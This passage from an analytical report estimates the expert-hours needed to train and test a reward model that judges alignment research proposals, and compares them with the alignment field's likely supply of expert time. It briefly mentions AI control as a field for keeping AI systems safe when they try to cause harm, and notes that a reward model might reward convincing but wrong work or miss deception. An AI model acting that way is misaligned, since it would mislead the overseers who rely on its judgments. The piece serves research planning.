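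Two hours do not make a single review reliable. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed 166 of the same papers, and their average scores correlated at 0.55. To reproduce this with three reviews per paper, Arbuzov and colleagues had to assume that the random error in one review has 2.45 times the variance of the papers' quality. Two individual reviewers would then correlate at 1/(1 + 2.45), or 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two reviewers put two random papers in the same order is

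1/2 + arcsin(0.29)/π = 59%

For two panels of three reviewers, the figure is 69%. It may not rise much even when the judges know the work better. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

A two-hour review takes 20 times as long as a first judgment in TASTE and raises agreement from 53% to 59%. By the measure used above, this makes each comparison worth about three times as much. Papers and proposals differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test of extra time. But if the relationship is similar for alignment research, slow reviews are a good use of expert time only if a reward model learns several times as much from the written reasons as from the verdict.

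## How many alignment experts there are and how many hours they could give

The most detailed public count of alignment researchers is about a year old. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that technical AI safety research had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in 2022. Policy, governance and advocacy had the equivalent of another 500, but that work seldom prepares a person to judge a technical proposal.

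### Counting the field

McAleese listed 67 active organizations and estimated the technical staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, though the final figure for each was "an intuitive guess". The 2022 figure is consistent with the estimate that Benjamin Hilton (not the Jacob Hilton who asked how much alignment data we will need) made for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). He estimated 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

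A curve fitted to McAleese's data grows by 21% a year, which would bring the 2025 count to about 730 in 2026. The true rate may be higher, because McAleese assumed that every organization had always had its current staff, so the measured growth comes only from new organizations and omits hiring at existing ones. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are counted from 2010.

Several readers thought McAleese's estimates of 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI were too low. McAleese had counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and accepted that many other staff might contribute some of their time. Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were all higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that the new assumption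 about past staff explained part of the increase, which makes the increase weaker evidence of an undercount.

Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, provides a rough check. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Replacing McAleese's 85 for the large companies with 373 would raise the 2025 total from 604 to about 890. But the summary doesn't define safety staff, and some of the 373 may work on policy or on preventing everyday misuse.

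There is no reliable count for 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed three years of writing on hiring in the field and called for someone to publish one. Combining Olson's 373 with a year of growth at McAleese's other organizations gives about 1,000 FTEs. The calculations below use 600, the last actual count. Using 1,000 instead would raise every result by two thirds.

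### From people to hours

A full-time researcher works about 1,800 hours a year, so the hours available for rating are

hours = FTEs × 1,800 × share who qualify as experts × share of their time spent rating

At 600 FTEs, the field works 1.08 million hours a year. If everyone spent 5% of their time rating research, they would provide 54,000 hours. If only one person in five is qualified, the total falls to 10,800 hours, or 90 hours each from 120 people. The 5% and the one in five are both assumptions, and the total is proportional to each.

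| Share who qualify | People | 1% of their time | 5% of their time | 10% of their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 1,080 | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| 20% | 120 | 2,160 | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| 50% | 300 | 5,400 | 27,000 | 54,000 |
| 100% | 600 | 10,800 | 54,000 | 108,000 |

The qualified share depends partly on what counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It names only a few groups, including the Alignment Research Center, which has four FTEs in McAleese's table. A commenter who also counted work such as interpretability and supervising current models put the number at "a few hundred people". If that means 300, about half of McAleese's 600 would qualify. But people outside this group can still judge some proposals well. For example, a researcher who builds tests for dangerous capabilities could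 easily spot a badly designed test.

Requiring experience would reduce the number of eligible experts further, because a fast-growing field is mostly newcomers. At 21% growth a year, the field four years ago was 1/1.21⁴, or 47%, of its present size. Even if nobody had left since, fewer than half of today's researchers could have four years of experience. With a two-year minimum, at most 68% would qualify. The right minimum is unclear, since the TASTE judges had between six months and four years of experience and Baig and colleagues did not show that the more experienced ones judged better.

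Five percent of working time is a lot to ask of volunteers. A researcher who reviews six papers for each of three conferences a year, at two hours per paper, spends 36 hours reviewing, or 2% of a working year. Employers could require more, but the best judges are already in demand for other work. Zurek reports that the field has many capable junior researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them. Technical research fellowships alone expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellow needed one hour a week from a senior researcher for ten weeks, mentoring would take at least 20,000 hours, nearly twice the 10,800 hours available for rating.

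Published studies have used far less expert time than any total in the table. The ten TASTE judges spent 90 hours in total, and 10,800 hours would be 120 times that. Si and colleagues' 298 reviews of language processing ideas took about 160 hours, and Goel and colleagues' evaluation of research plans took 225. The 28 safety researchers in the August 2026 study gave at most about 240 hours, which they spent proposing ideas instead of judging them. These studies needed only enough judgments to measure something, so they don't show how much time experts would give if a developer paid them well. Nobody has yet tested whether alignment researchers would keep rating carefully for 90 hours a year.

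### How much of this one developer could use

The 10,800 hours are spread over many employers. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. If one in five qualifies and gives 5% of their time, the company gets 720 hours a year from its own staff. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200. If all of them do technical research, the same assumptions give OpenAI 3,600 hours a year. To collect 10,800 hours internally in a year, OpenAI would need 15% of the time of its 40 qualified people, and Anthropic would need 75% of the time of its eight.

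Competing developers have little reason to pool their labels. A good set of labels would help a rival train its own research model, and the proposals that experts read could reveal what a company is planning. Researchers at universities and nonprofits could rate proposals for several companies under confidentiality agreements. But if each company keeps its labels private, experts will spend time making similar judgments for each one.

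Experts also specialize, and Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers only proposals from their own narrow areas. McAleese assigned each organization to one category. The table adds up the FTEs in each category and converts them to hours, again assuming that one person in five is qualified and gives 5% of their time.

| Category | FTEs | Rating hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental research | 190 | 3,400 |
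| Interpretability | 122 | 2,200 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 1,800 |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 1,500 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 500 |
| AI security | 21 | 400 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 200 |
| AI control | 11 | 200 |
| Other | 37 | 700 |

The counts for the smallest categories are too low. AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm) is listed at 11 FTEs because only two organizations specialize in it. Other organizations also work on control, and McAleese put all of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability. Even so, a developer building a reward model for control or theory would depend on a few dozen people at most, and the personal preferences of two or three of them could shape the whole model.

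Timing reduces the usable supply further, because experts have to label new outputs between rounds of training. Suppose a developer runs three rounds a year and allows two weeks of labelling in each. If experts spread their rating evenly over a 50-week year, only 12% of their hours, or about 1,300 of the 10,800, fall in those six weeks. To fit all 90 hours into the six weeks, each expert would have to rate for 15 hours a week, around 40% of a normal working week. A developer could arrange this with its own staff by planning ahead, but outside researchers have their own deadlines.

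### What could enlarge the supply within two years

In the first year, growth at 21% a year would add about 2,300 hours to the 10,800, if the qualified share stays the same. The fellowships might add much more. MATS, one of the best-known programs, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows graduating in 2026 did the same, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in one year, more than twice McAleese's count.

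The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Some fellows probably attend more than one program, and others may continue part-time or join groups that McAleese did not list. Zurek also doubts that the 80% applies to less prestigious programs, especially short or remote ones. Still, even 300 graduates giving 90 hours each would provide 27,000 hours. These graduates would have about as much experience as the newest TASTE judges. A developer could have them rate some of the same proposals as senior researchers, and keep the graduates whose ratings agree most with the researchers'.

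*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) suggested that there were plausibly 100,000 machine learning researchers and about 300 alignment researchers. If 1% of those machine learning researchers could learn to judge alignment proposals and each gave 18 hours, those 1,000 people would supply 18,000 hours. The field already spends many hours reviewing papers, including an estimated 184,000 for NeurIPS 2026.

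These researchers could probably judge whether an experiment has the right baselines or repeats earlier work. They have less practice judging whether its result would matter for alignment, so their labels on that question might reflect what their own field values. Developers could therefore ask them only about technical soundness and save alignment researchers' time for judging importance. This would work less well where the two questions are hard to separate, since a baseline that is sound for measuring performance can be useless for detecting deception.

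Experienced outsiders could also move into alignment, although Zurek finds few programs that bring them in on a large scale. In November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added a recent exception, the Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. Such people might become useful judges within a year, but they would also be in demand as researchers and managers, so they would spend only part of their time rating.

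AI assistance could help experts produce more labels per hour, but how many more depends on the task. Reading a 250-word proposal takes about a minute, so a tool that summarized it would save little of the six minutes that a TASTE judge spent. An assistant could save more time on papers. If checking references and code takes half of a two-hour review, and an assistant cuts that half by 80%, the review falls to 72 minutes. The 10,800 hours would then cover 9,000 reviews instead of 5,400. However, experts who rely on the same assistant also share its errors.

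## The estimate in expert-hours, set against the supply

Expert time goes into judging outputs to train the reward model, others to test it, and new ones once the policy has changed.

hours = (training items × raters per item × time per rating) + testing + refreshing

An item is one output that experts read, such as a proposal, an experiment plan or a paper. If no item appears in more than one comparison, the conventional estimate of 50,000 comparisons requires 100,000 items. A written assessment of the kind Ye and Benton collected covers one item.

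### Training labels for proposals and papers

A TASTE judge took 6 minutes to rate a 250-word proposal, and the four judges assigned to it spent 40 minutes in total, including discussion. The table below uses 4 hours for a full paper. This is one hour more than the average time per review estimated by reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval. The extra hour, for checking code and data, is a guess, with some support from Si and colleagues, who found that reviewers of finished projects considered more factors than reviewers of ideas did, especially the rigor of the experiments and how well the method worked.

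The percentages compare the expert-hours required in each case with two estimates of the hours available in a year. The first estimate, 54,000 hours, assumes that all 600 technical safety researchers give 5% of their time. The second, 10,800 hours, assumes that only one in five of them is qualified.

| Judgment | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick rating of a proposal, 6 minutes | 100 hours (0.2% / 0.9%) | 1,000 hours (2% / 9%) | 10,000 hours (19% / 93%) |
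| Four raters with discussion, 40 minutes | 670 hours (1% / 6%) | 6,700 hours (12% / 62%) | 67,000 hours (120% / 620%) |
| One review of a full paper, 4 hours | 4,000 hours (7% / 37%) | 40,000 hours (74% / 370%) | 400,000 hours (740% / 3,700%) |

Five of the six estimates for proposals fit within even the smaller supply. Labeling 1,000 papers also fits, but 10,000 would take three quarters of the larger supply and almost four times the smaller one. One reader per paper may also be too few. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that four to five reviewers read each finished project in Si and colleagues' study. With four readers each, even 1,000 papers would take 16,000 hours.

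Written feedback adds to the time each proposal takes. If we assume that an expert types 40 words a minute and writes a 400-word assessment, the writing takes ten minutes and raises a quick rating from 6 minutes to 16. The first row then becomes about 270, 2,700 and 27,000 hours, and the smaller supply no longer covers 100,000 items. The second row would double if all four raters wrote assessments and rise by a quarter if only one did. The 4 hours for a paper already include writing the review.

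Each of Ye and Benton's updates used half as many assessments as the first version of the reward model, so two updates double every number in the table. Starting with 100,000 quick ratings then takes 20,000 hours in total, and starting with 10,000 items rated by four people each takes about 13,300. Both totals exceed the smaller supply but are well within the larger one.

The number of items also depends on how good the policy's work has to be. The formula of Aouad and colleagues implies that making the average output as good as the best of 50 takes at least 72 hours of quick ratings. Matching the best of 1,000 takes at least 1,180 hours, and matching the best of 10,000 takes at least 10,000 hours. These figures assume that one labelled output in 100 is relevant to a given prompt and that every comparison uses two new proposals.

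### The cost of testing

A developer who wants to know how often a reward model agrees with experts needs enough test pairs to keep the margin of error small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If a share p of n independent answers is correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a margin of error E, the number of pairs is therefore

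n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

If p is 77%, the estimated human agreement on TASTE, a margin of five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.177 / 0.0025, or about 270 pairs, and a margin of two points requires about 1,700. The TASTE estimate is based on 85 pairs, which would give a margin of about nine points even if the pairs were independent.

The table gives the cost of one test in which every pair consists of two new items.

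| Margin | Pairs | Items | Quick ratings | Four raters with discussion | Full papers, one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 270 | 540 | 54 hours | 360 hours | 2,160 hours |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 3,400 | 340 hours | 2,270 hours | 13,600 hours |

A single precise test on papers would take more expert-hours than the smaller supply provides in a year. A test on proposals takes relatively few, but a developer has to repeat it whenever the policy or the field of research changes. Testing in four fields, at the start and after each of two updates, makes 12 tests. If one expert quickly rates each pair, these would take about 650 hours at the wider margin and 4,100 at the narrower one. Measuring how often two experts agree would double these figures, because both have to read every pair.

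Using each proposal in several pairs saves reading time, as Baig and colleagues did when they built 92 pairs from 50 proposals. But the pairs are then no longer independent. Survey researchers use the design effect to correct for this. When a test has m questions from each source, and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the number of questions has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

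Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula against real tests of language models. ρ was about 0.74 for variants of the same mathematics question and typically about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. With ten pairs per source, the 270 pairs would have to increase to about 360 if ρ were 0.04 and about 2,070 if it were 0.74. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions.

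Nobody has published ρ for research proposals, where the shared source could be a prompt, a proposal or a rater. A developer can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results. Qiu used 10 AI systems' results on the programming test to predict how much concentrating the test on fewer repositories would widen the spread of scores for 119 other systems. For tests that drew on at least two repositories, the typical prediction was within 3% of the median result. Baig and colleagues' results for 19 models on the same 92 pairs could serve as a pilot for research proposals.

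Estimating ρ from the new test alone is unreliable when the test has few sources. In Qiu's experiment, the 95% intervals from one common method contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. A test built from two experts' labels would have the same weakness.

Two methods save expert time without this problem. The first is to compare reward models on the same pairs. If two models are each right about 77% of the time and their successes correlate at 0.5, 270 shared pairs are enough to measure the difference between them to within five points. Separate tests would need about 540 pairs for each model for the same precision. The second is to have a reward model judge every pair several times, which takes no extra expert time. This applies to models that write out their reasoning and may reach a different verdict each time. In one of Miller's examples, four attempts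 per question halve the variance of the score, although no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

### A middle estimate

The table sets out low, middle and high values for a reward model that judges proposals or experiment plans.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the first batch | 1,500 | 3,000 | 100,000 | Low: assumption. Middle: Ye and Benton's lighter schedule. High: 50,000 separate comparisons |
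| Updates, each half the size of the first batch | 1 | 2 | 6 | Middle: two updates, as counted for Ye and Benton. Low and high: assumptions |
| Saving from choosing items | 3 times | 1.5 times | None | Tests of active learning, mostly on chatbot answers |
| Items for testing | 540 | 2,000 | 10,200 | Low: 270 pairs, once. Middle: one clean measurement and ten checks of the kind Ye and Benton used. High: 1,700 pairs, three times |
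| Raters per item | 1 | 2 | 4 | Low and middle: assumptions. High: TASTE |
| Time per rating | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Low: TASTE. Middle: close to the 32 minutes that reviewers spent on 1,100-word ideas. High: assumption |

The saving applies only to training items, since tests need a random sample. The formula becomes

hours = [first batch × (1 + updates/2) / saving + test items] × raters × time

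and the middle values give

[3,000 × 2 / 1.5 + 2,000] × 2 × 0.5 = 6,000 hours

Training accounts for 4,000 of the hours and testing for 2,000. The number of raters is probably the least well supported of the middle values. Ye and Benton's expert was a single AI model, and human experts disagree more with one another, so the estimate includes a second rater to allow for noise. A developer could spend the same hours on twice as many training items with one rater each.

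The total is 11% of the larger supply and 56% of the smaller one. One company would find it much harder to cover the total alone. Under the assumptions behind the smaller supply, Anthropic's 40 technical safety researchers could provide 720 hours a year.

The updates also have to arrive on time. With the middle values, each update takes 1,000 expert-hours. If experts spread 10,800 hours evenly over a 50-week year, they provide 216 a week, so each update delays policy training by almost five weeks.

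### Which inputs move the answer most

Changing one input at a time, while the others stay at their middle values, gives these totals.

| Input changed | Hours at the low value | Hours at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the first batch | 4,000 | 135,000 |
| Time per rating | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Raters per item | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Items for testing | 4,540 | 14,200 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 10,000 |
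| Saving from choosing items | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The size of the first batch affects the estimate far more than any other input, because estimates of that size differ widely. It is also the only input whose high value pushes the estimate above the larger supply. The extra 129,000 hours might achieve fairly little. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, if one labelled output in 100 is relevant to a prompt, going from 1,500 comparisons to 50,000 raises the limit on the policy's improvement by about 42%. They leave testing this with human preferences to future work.

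Time per rating comes next, and its range would be wider if it included papers. At 4 hours per item, the middle estimate rises to 48,000 hours, nearly all of the larger supply. Active learning, though heavily researched, changes the total by only a factor of two across its plausible range. It may also help less when several experts supply the labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection when the labels came from crowdworkers. The paper suggests this was likely because the crowdworkers' preferences conflicted. The labels were for simulated control tasks, so the result may not apply to text.

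Setting every input to its high value would give 1.6 million hours, more than the whole field works in a year. Nobody proposes that combination, because people who want 100,000 labels have quick ratings in mind. Combining the low values doesn't work well either, because a threefold saving would reduce a first batch of 1,500 items to 500, and Ye and Benton recommend at least 1,000 for fine-tuning.

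The supply of expert-hours is about as uncertain as the number needed. The same 600 people could provide from 1,080 to 108,000 hours a year, depending on how many qualify and how much time they give. The middle estimate of hours needed is more than five times the low figure and 6% of the high one. Better evidence on who can judge proposals well would therefore narrow the answer about as much as better evidence on the number of labels.

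### Savings that overlap

Published savings shouldn't simply be multiplied together, because many of them measure partly the same thing. A developer might start from the 100,000 plans that Ye and Benton's expert graded in direct training. Written feedback cut that number by a factor of 10. Asghari and colleagues report another factor of 10, and Skywork-Reward-V2 had at least 52 final comparisons for each human label. Dividing 100,000 by all three factors leaves 19 plans, which is far too few for fine-tuning.

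The first two factors overlap because both include the benefit of collecting labels while the policy changes. Asghari and colleagues also tested a method that retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 choices, and a method that updated both continuously but picked pairs at random. Both did much better than collecting all the labels in advance, so part of the tenfold saving does not come from choosing which pairs to label. Only the part that comes from choosing pairs, estimated here as a factor of 1.5, can reduce Ye and Benton's count further.

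Written feedback lowers the number of items needed but raises the time each one takes, so a developer who uses the lower count from Ye and Benton can't also use the 6 minutes from TASTE. The middle estimate therefore uses 30 minutes.

The Skywork ratio measures how many machine labels each human label supported, not how many human labels the project avoided. Machine labels reduce expert-hours only where they replace judgments that experts would otherwise have made. Their savings also overlap with those from active learning, because both mainly spare experts the items whose labels are easy to predict. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 items are easy and an AI model labels them correctly, leaving 400 for the experts. Active learning alone would have cut the 1,000 to 667, mostly by skipping the same easy items. Applying its factor of 1.5 to the remaining 400 gives 267, but that is justified only if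 the hard items also repeat one another. The remaining items probably take longer to judge, so expert time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of items.

None of these methods reduces testing. As training takes fewer expert-hours, testing becomes a larger share of the total. Machine labels also add to the testing, because experts have to check a sample of them.

### What each view puts into the formula

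The four views on how many labels are needed imply different inputs. The table gives a simple version of each, with one rater per item and 2,000 test items. The training items include those for updates.

| View | Training items | Time per training item | Time per test item | Total hours | Share of 10,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of labels | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 10,200 | 94% |
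| A few thousand detailed reviews | 6,000 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 7,000 | 65% |
| Mostly other signals | 1,000 (assumed) | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,500 | 14% |
| No sufficient number | – | – | – | No figure | – |

The first two views differ by a factor of 17 in the number of training items but by a factor of less than 1.5 in total hours, so the main practical difference is how experts should spend their time. The conventional view depends on quick ratings being informative enough, which is doubtful given that the TASTE judges' first judgments agreed only 53% of the time. The second view depends on a reward model learning as much from human reviews as from an AI expert's reviews.

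The third view requires by far the fewest expert-hours. Two thirds of them go to testing, so the total depends heavily on how many kinds of research the reward model has to cover. If each of four fields needed its own 2,000 test items, the total would rise from 1,500 hours to 4,500. The estimate leaves out the resources needed for the other signals, such as computing for experiments. It also applies only if those signals exist for the kind of research in question.

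The arithmetic can't account for the fourth view. More items and more raters reduce the errors that differ between experts, but the formula has no term for the errors they share. Testing doesn't measure those shared errors either, because the same kind of expert decides which test answers are correct. A reward model could pass every test within a margin of two points and still reward work that is convincing but wrong.

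A developer could add the time needed to test which proposals work to the estimate. Si and colleagues' researchers needed roughly 100 hours per idea, so carrying out 100 proposals would take about 10,000 hours, more than the whole middle estimate. Those hours need not come from the experts who rate proposals, and AI agents could do much of the work. But experts would still have to decide what the results mean for safety, and they could share mistakes about that too.
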